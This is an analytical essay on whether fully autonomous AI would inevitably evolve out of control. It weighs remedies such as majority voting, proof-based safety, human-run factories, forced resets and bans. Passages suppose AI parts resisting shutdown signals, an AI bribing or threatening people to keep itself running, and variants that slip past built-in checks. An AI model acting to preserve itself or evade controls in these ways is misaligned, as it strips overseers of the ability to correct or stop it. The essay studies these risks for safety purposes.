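The best AI systems are already broad, and in software they are increasingly autonomous. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* compares how long different kinds of software task can be, in human working time, before an AI fails half of them. On tasks whose results are easy to check, the limit seems to be about 20 times longer than on the standard tasks used by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities. On tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies, the limit is shorter than on METR's. So how autonomous these systems are depends greatly on what people ask them to do.

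Cotra thinks AIs are close to adequate at AI research. She expects that if agents replaced all human AI researchers today, they would get badly stuck and progress would stop within weeks, but she wouldn't be amazed to learn that they could already barely keep research going. She also observes that nobody would notice when AIs became adequate, because no company hands its research to AIs that can only just do it.

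Agents' ability to learn while in use is further behind. In January 2026, Cotra listed learning on the job and flexible long-term memory among the abilities in which agents still lagged behind people. Agents can write notes for themselves and one another. This is enough for the kind of selection in the customer service example, but it's a modest form of learning compared with what Ellen describes.

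AI still depends on people almost completely for its hardware, as it did in the self-replication tests. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to keep today's AI running. She would like somebody to map the whole chain of production and track this number as it falls. Once the number reached the thousands or hundreds, a few people whom an AI had bribed or threatened might be enough to keep that AI running.

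Cotra thinks it more likely than not that AI will be able to do without people entirely within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, gives this less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, with a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens. He has watched self-driving cars and delivery robots take much longer than people expected, and thinks a robot that needs a new elbow every week can't replace a worker. Much of the knowledge that keeps a chip factory running has also never been written down. Cotra replies that the main obstacle is robots' brains more than their bodies, and that AIs could learn unwritten skills by training on the job or by trial and error.

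### Might full autonomy never pay?

Ellen doesn't expect fully autonomous AI in the next few years, because making machines work without people takes a lot of tinkering, which people have to do at first. In a footnote, he reports Igor Krawczuk's argument that companies might never build it. The supply chains that keep the hardware working would cost too much to build and run without people. Machines are also a risky investment, since a company can dismiss workers in a recession but still has to pay for the robots it has bought. And people are very adaptable. They heal by themselves, live on food they find locally and deal with problems outside their job description.

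Krawczuk therefore expects companies to keep people wherever work is unpredictable, and to use AI to watch them, direct them and reduce the skill their jobs require, so that they have less bargaining power. Lee similarly expects companies to use robots to automate 95% to 99% of a job and hire somebody for the rest. If keeping AI running takes 30 million people today, automating 99% of the work would still leave 300,000, many of them in places like a mine in Chile where only a person on the spot can help.

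This argument is reasonable for what companies will find profitable at present prices, but prices change. Cotra expects chip-makers and AI companies to automate themselves as fast as they can, because demand for chips already exceeds what factories can easily supply. A government preparing for war might pay for autonomy that no company would buy, and an AI that wanted to survive without people wouldn't judge the last 1% by whether it was profitable.

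Krawczuk's argument also doesn't count against Ellen's theory, which concerns what fully autonomous AI would do if it existed. But the argument does affect how urgent the theory is. If people always remain cheaper than machines for some essential task, the machinery will still depend on them, and the conflict over physical needs will never take the form Ellen describes.

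## Does answering one argument require answering the other?

Ellen thinks nobody can answer either argument before the other. To stop an AI's parts from evolving, a controller would have to find and correct the harmful variants, and the limits of control prevent that. To get round those limits in a changing world, the controller would have to keep learning, and then it would start to evolve too. If this dependence has no exceptions, nobody could solve the two problems one at a time. That wouldn't quite prove them unsolvable, since somebody might solve both at once.

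### From evolution to control

In *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’*, Ellen argues that a controller has to predict which code raises the risk of extinction before it can correct that code. A fully autonomous AI learns both by computing new code and through selection among its parts, whereas the controller learns only by computing. Ellen infers that the AI can come to cause more kinds of effect than the controller can learn to predict, even if the controller has equal computing power and storage. He also expects selection to favour variants that built-in checks don't detect. These variants would arise inside the machinery itself, so developers couldn't lock them out as they can human attackers.

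Lewontin's three conditions suggest a remedy that needs much less prediction. Removing any one of them stops selection. For example, the AI could replace all its factories on the same schedule and allow each exactly one successor. In the Price equation, w is then the same for every factory, so its covariance with any trait z is zero, including traits nobody has noticed. The AI has to count successors, but it doesn't have to understand how the factories differ. Ofria's last check on his evolving programs worked similarly, by tracking how fast they copied themselves.

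Counting successors is still a form of control, and it could fail. For example, a repair robot might carry habits from one factory to the next without anyone recording a copy. So Ellen is right that stopping evolution requires control, but it may require control only over copying and replacement, not over everything the copies do.

He has another reason to think a self-sufficient AI couldn't keep running under such restrictions. In a footnote, he argues that calculation alone can't keep hardware working, because the real world doesn't behave like a closed system that we can model. Engineers who get stuck often try variations until one happens to work, and he sees evolution as the same kind of experiment on a vast scale. The limits of control would then help explain why evolution must occur as well as why nobody could stop it.

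The observation about engineers is correct, but engineers usually experiment in a workshop and then decide which version to manufacture. An AI could do this too, testing variations in one isolated factory before changing the others. Boudry and Friederich would call that breeding. An AI that bred its machines would adapt more slowly than one that let every factory experiment, but Ellen would have to show that it adapted too slowly to keep itself going.

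### The regress of controllers

The dependence also runs in the other direction, starting from speed. Ellen argues that a controller must run on artificial hardware to keep up with a fully autonomous AI. It must also keep learning about the AI and the world, and maintain its own hardware. It therefore becomes a second fully autonomous AI or merges with the first, and either way the result needs another controller. Mistakes lead to the same problem, because something has to correct the controller's errors, and something else has to correct the corrector's.

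This regress rules out control only if supervision gets no easier from one level to the next. If each controller needs a hundredth as many parts as the system below it, then the third controller above a system with a billion parts needs only a thousand, which people could inspect by hand.

Ellen would reject the figure of a hundredth, because his controller has to predict how the AI will affect people and so needs a model of the world about as good as the AI's own. That is reasonable for a controller with such a broad task. But a controller that only has to confirm that every factory runs an approved design needs little knowledge of the world and may not need to learn at all.

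The claimed dependence therefore has to be tested against particular remedies. The table uses the steps of Petillo's argument.

| Remedy | What it attacks | Does the other argument have to fail too? | Cost in generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copying with error checks | Accidental variation (step 3) | Not for stored data, but yes for anything that keeps learning | Exact copies can't learn |
| Human-run manufacture | Machines that reproduce themselves (step 2) | No, though people have to keep control of the factories | Full autonomy, but not breadth |
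| Unchanging core with changeable tools | Drift in the AI's goals (steps 4 and 6) | Yes, unless the tools can't multiply without approval | The core can't revise its principles |
| Proof-based design | Insufficient control (step 5) | Partly, because the proof has to cover how the system changes | Designs that nobody can verify |
| Limited scope or lifetime | Time for selection to work (steps 4 and 6) | Not if people enforce the limit from outside | Long or far-reaching tasks |
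| An AI that shuts itself down | The conclusion (step 9) | Not if it acts early enough | Everything it would have done later |
| Not building general AI | The assumption that such an AI exists | No | All of it |

### What a majority vote can correct

Exact copying is the remedy that engineers understand best. Suppose three computers store the same bit, and each independently has a 1% chance of getting it wrong. A majority vote is wrong only if at least two of them are, and the chance of that is

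3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or about 0.03%. With five computers, it falls to about 0.001%.

Voting doesn't protect against a fault that all the computers share. If a tenth of each computer's failures come from a shared cause, such as a flaw in their common design, the three-way vote fails about 0.12% of the time. Adding computers can't bring this below 0.1%.

A critic who commented on *The Control Problem* argued that an AI aligned just long enough to act once could design a more robust successor. The successor would have enough error-correcting codes that its copies would almost certainly never be corrupted before the heat death of the universe. Ellen replied that the critic was crediting these codes with "a magical quality" across levels of abstraction, and that the burden of proof was on the critic.

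The critic has a strong case about stored data. Sandberg's work with Armstrong on backup copies shows that information can have a good chance of lasting for ever. The theory's defenders discussed error correction with Sandberg at length, and one of them recommended the conversation to a sceptical reader of Petillo's *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*. This defender accepted that engineers can correct individual bits with high confidence and that backups work well in aeronautics, but pointed out that a general AI's software, unlike an aircraft's, would be constantly changing.

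Ellen explains why change matters by considering errors at larger and larger scales. A stored copy is enough to correct a flipped bit, but it is harder to say what counts as an error in a program's output. A list of forbidden words could include "kill bill", but that might refer to a film, a vote in parliament or a murder. A neural network that has learned from the world may contain a harmful response that appears only after one particular input, so it can behave perfectly for weeks beforehand. In a self-maintaining industry, an error may come from how the machines affect one another rather than from any one place.

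Suppose three copies of an AI all have the goal of keeping the people downstream of a factory healthy. Over the years, all three learn to measure health by counting patients at the local clinic, because those figures arrive first. When the clinic closes, the count falls to zero, and all three copies vote that people are healthier than ever, even though no bit has flipped in any of them.

Suppose one copy learns that the measure has stopped working. The other two outvote it, and the error check overwrites its correct belief. Treating disagreement as a sign of error works for copies that should stay identical, but copies that are supposed to learn will sometimes disagree because one of them has learned something.

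Comparing the copies with a stored version of the original goal wouldn't help either, because all three have the same wording and have drifted only in how they apply it. To notice this drift, a checker has to understand what the goal was for, so correcting errors becomes the alignment problem again.

### The unchanging core

The reader who proposed an unchanging core under *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’* noticed part of this difficulty. They said they were unsure what it means for values to drift, as opposed to adapting the same principles to new knowledge.

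The proposal relies on redundancy to correct errors so well that the core never changes. The core would be the only fully autonomous AI, its goals would be inseparable from its intelligence, and it would completely control the changeable machines. The reader also asked whether any physically possible being that wanted to resist drift could do so for a billion years, and if not, for a million or a thousand.

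Ellen passed the questions on to Landry, who answered in writing. According to Ellen, one of Landry's clarifications was that a substrate can be artificial without being hard. Ellen had written about hard parts such as chips because they make the reasoning simpler. So the argument would still apply to an AI made of something softer if its physical needs differed from ours. This answers the reader's doubts about what an AI would be made of, but it leaves open whether its goals could stay fixed.

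Landry came closer to that question in a written exchange under Petillo's essay. Another reader had suggested that a superintelligence could get rid of its subsystems and become a monolith. Landry asked whether we are supposed to imagine a complex learning machine without any parts. The reader replied that when a human decides to jump off a cliff, their arm can't decide to stay behind. Landry answered that human brains have multiple aspects too, and asked whether the reader had ever held more than one opinion. The reader said that all of those aspects would die with the brain.

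Landry is right that every learning machine has parts, but the cliff example shows that those parts can survive or be destroyed together, and this matters more for selection than how many there are. If no part of the core can outlast the others or make more copies of itself, the parts don't differ in fitness. A core that fits in one building might come close to this, but an industry spread over several continents couldn't, because a factory in one place can easily survive the loss of a factory elsewhere.

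So the core could keep its goals as data, but it would still depend on learning machines for information about people. In the clinic example, a core with good, unchangeable goals would still receive falsely positive reports. Whether the learning machines evolve depends on whether they can spread without the core's approval. If they can't, the remedy works by restricting reproduction. If they can, the problem has moved from the core's goals to the machines it relies on.

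### Keeping people in the factories

If people make the chips and build the machines, no hardware variant can reproduce without their help. People then have to keep the AI from running the factories, largely through locks, inspections and decisions not to automate certain jobs. They can do this without predicting what the AI will learn. The AI could still have very broad abilities, so this remedy gives up much less generality than the unchanging core seems to.

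Selection continues in other forms. People will order more of the machines that seem useful, and software can spread through existing computers, as the false promises of refunds did in the customer service example. But buyers depend on the same air and water as everyone else, so they have a reason to stop buying machines that poison them. This greatly weakens the step from incompatible physical needs to extinction.

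Petillo considers a version of this remedy in which an aligned AI chooses to stay dependent on people by refusing to automate tasks that it could. He objects that if safety depends on an AI restraining itself, somebody else will probably build one that doesn't. The cautious AI might try to stop them, but he thinks it would have to give up integrity to gain power. This objection is serious, but it is about competition. An unregulated rival could defeat this remedy even if selection inside an AI were easy to control.

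### Proofs that depend on a model

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues describe a family of proof-based methods in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). These combine a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification in that model. For a chip factory, the model might describe how waste moves down a river, the specification might limit the solvent in drinking water, and the proof would show that the factory's control program never lets the solvent exceed that limit.

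Because the developers choose a design they can verify, the undecidability of arbitrary programs doesn't stop them. Their guarantees can also be quantitative, which fits Ellen's standard of a guaranteed ceiling on the chance of human extinction over, say, 500 years. If the ceiling were 1%, the risk would have to average about 1 in 50,000 a year.

The proof's weak point is its model. If waste can seep through the ground into wells but the model includes only the river, the proof can be valid even while people drink contaminated water. Selection makes this more likely when factories are free to change, because the solvent that spreads may be a new one that the model doesn't cover. Updating the model requires something that keeps learning, and Ellen would say the regress begins again there.

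Developers could instead restrict what may change. Suppose a factory can use only solvents on an approved list, and the proof covers every solvent on it. Nobody then has to predict which solvents the factory might discover, because it can't adopt a new one without a new proof. The factory may miss a cheaper or cleaner process. The restriction also has to hold in the physical factory as well as its software, so somebody has to check the deliveries.

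### Too little time to evolve

Restricting an AI's lifetime counters selection more directly, because selection needs many rounds of replacement. One reader suggested that an aligned AI might schedule its own destruction for a given date, with a system in place for people to create a fresh version. The drifted values would disappear with the old machine. People would only have to store the original design, and a majority vote protects stored data well.

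Suppose an AI replaces its parts every month and is reset after ten years. A variant with a 3% advantage would become about 35 times as common in that time. If it began in one part in 100,000, it would be in only about 0.035% of parts at the reset. From the same start, a variant with a 30% advantage would reach half of the parts in under four years. A fixed lifetime therefore works well against slow drift, but a fast variant has to be caught in some other way.

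The reset also has to be complete, because a shutdown selects for the parts that are hardest to switch off. If one part in a million doesn't respond to the signal, only parts of that kind will remain. They are dangerous if they can rebuild the industry by themselves, but much less so if people control the power supply and the chip factories. A limited lifetime therefore works best together with human-run manufacture.

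Limiting an AI's scope has a similar effect. An AI that runs one factory can do harm, but its variants have nowhere else to spread. If people connect ten thousand of these AIs and let them copy one another's methods, the limit on each one does little to stop variants from spreading.

### Would an aligned AI switch itself off?

All these remedies assume that somebody other than the AI recognises the danger. In the discussion under *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, one reader imagined a villager who loves his neighbours but has been bitten by a werewolf. He learns that at the next full moon he will turn into a monster and kill them all, and that nobody will be able to stop him. The reader argued that if people can work out that a superintelligence would not stay aligned, the superintelligence could too, and if it really wanted what we want, it would shut itself down. It was also suggested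 there that a more capable villager would first make sure that no werewolf could ever bite anyone again.

Landry objected that the story is circular, because the reader must already assume that the villager cares about people and can protect them. For an AI, this means assuming that it is aligned at the start and stays aligned long enough to matter. Landry also thought that an AI that found alignment with people impossible might stop caring about them and pursue some other goal, such as its own future.

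The first part of this reply is weaker than it looks, because Petillo's essay asks what would happen if alignment succeeded, so the reader may assume that the AI starts out aligned. The suggestion that it would stop caring is also odd. An AI that cannot stay aligned forever may still be able to keep people alive by switching itself off today, and if it wants people to live, its inability to stay aligned is a reason to do so. Landry's better point is that the AI may also have other goals, which might outweigh its wish to keep people alive.

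The earlier the AI acts, the less this remedy depends on the limits of control. The AI only has to accept the general argument, as some people already do, and act before its parts have spread far enough to resist. It can do this without identifying any harmful variant. Petillo suggests that shutting down in a laboratory might involve little more than convincing the operators that building superintelligence is a very bad idea. But to also prevent anyone else from building superintelligence, the AI may have to operate on a large scale first, and its parts could start to drift while it does.

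Another reader proposed a compromise in which the AI helps humanity for 20 years and then destroys itself. It could test its defences beforehand in 10,000 simulations of 100,000 years each. Landry answered that there might be several such AIs, one of which could refuse to destroy itself, and that some components of a single AI might try to preserve themselves. He also worried about how many assumptions the plan needed. Simulations would reveal little about threats that their designers had left out. But 20 years is far shorter than the centuries that Landry and Ellen usually discuss, so Landry would need to show that selection could cause the drift that quickly.

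Complete control would answer both arguments, because selection could not spread harmful variants if a controller caught every one. Stopping selection would answer only the evolution argument, since rare accidents could still happen. But remedies that limit reproduction, such as human-run factories, approved designs and enforced lifetimes, can weaken selection without anything close to complete control. A learning controller, or an immutable core with freely evolving tools, only moves the problem somewhere else, as Ellen predicts.

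### A permanent ban or a long pause?

Petillo says the right policy depends on how hard AI safety is. If it is easy, governments should avoid interfering with the market. If it is hard but solvable, people should look for solutions and perhaps slow AI development to gain time. If it is "impossible (or unreasonably difficult)", they should concentrate on stopping progress towards superintelligence. Landry and Ellen believe AI safety is impossible, so in their view the limit on what anyone may build would have to be permanent.

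Temporary bans don't require such a strong belief. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about misaligned AI, proposes a halt led by the United States and China. The halt would last until people can develop superintelligence safely, possibly for decades. The agreement would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10²². Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The agreement would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence, because better algorithms make smaller training runs more dangerous.

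Scher and colleagues base their proposal on the state of alignment research and on how bad a mistake would be. They consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable. They can therefore support a halt without deciding whether selection always defeats control, or whether selection inside an AI matters.

Any ban is itself a system of control, because inspectors have to detect and correct secret projects. Selection works against it, since anyone who cheats may gain an advantage. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. They consider a global ban practical because advanced AI needs thousands of specialised, expensive chips from a concentrated supply chain. Inspectors don't have to understand every AI project if they can track the chips that every dangerous project needs.

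This is a problem for anyone who defends a permanent ban by claiming that imperfect control always fails in the end. If a ban had a 1% chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 37% chance of lasting a century and less than a 1% chance of lasting 500 years. Landry and Ellen could reply that a ban doesn't have to be perfect to be better than building the machines, and that people could restore it if they caught a violation early enough. Both replies are sensible, but they also apply to the remedies that limit an AI's reproduction.

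Ellen argues against relying on further safety research because proposed solutions have often revealed new sub-problems. For instance, researchers who tried to design an AI that would shut itself down got stuck on how to define its goals. If a single crucial sub-problem is unsolvable, so is the whole problem, but a sub-problem is crucial only if there is no way round it. The regress of controllers may be crucial for an AI that has to supervise itself for ever, but it isn't for a machine that people build, inspect and replace.

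The case for continuing research is therefore strongest for methods that keep reproduction under human control, and for measuring how quickly unwanted variants spread. This work would be useful during a ban, and more useful if the ban failed. But if the dependence is strict, research meant to make fully autonomous AI safe can't succeed, and it might lead people to build such AI when they otherwise wouldn't.

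A permanent ban and a long pause might look almost the same for the next few decades. But Scher and colleagues would allow development to resume once people had solved the critical alignment problems, whereas Landry and Ellen hold that no solution exists.
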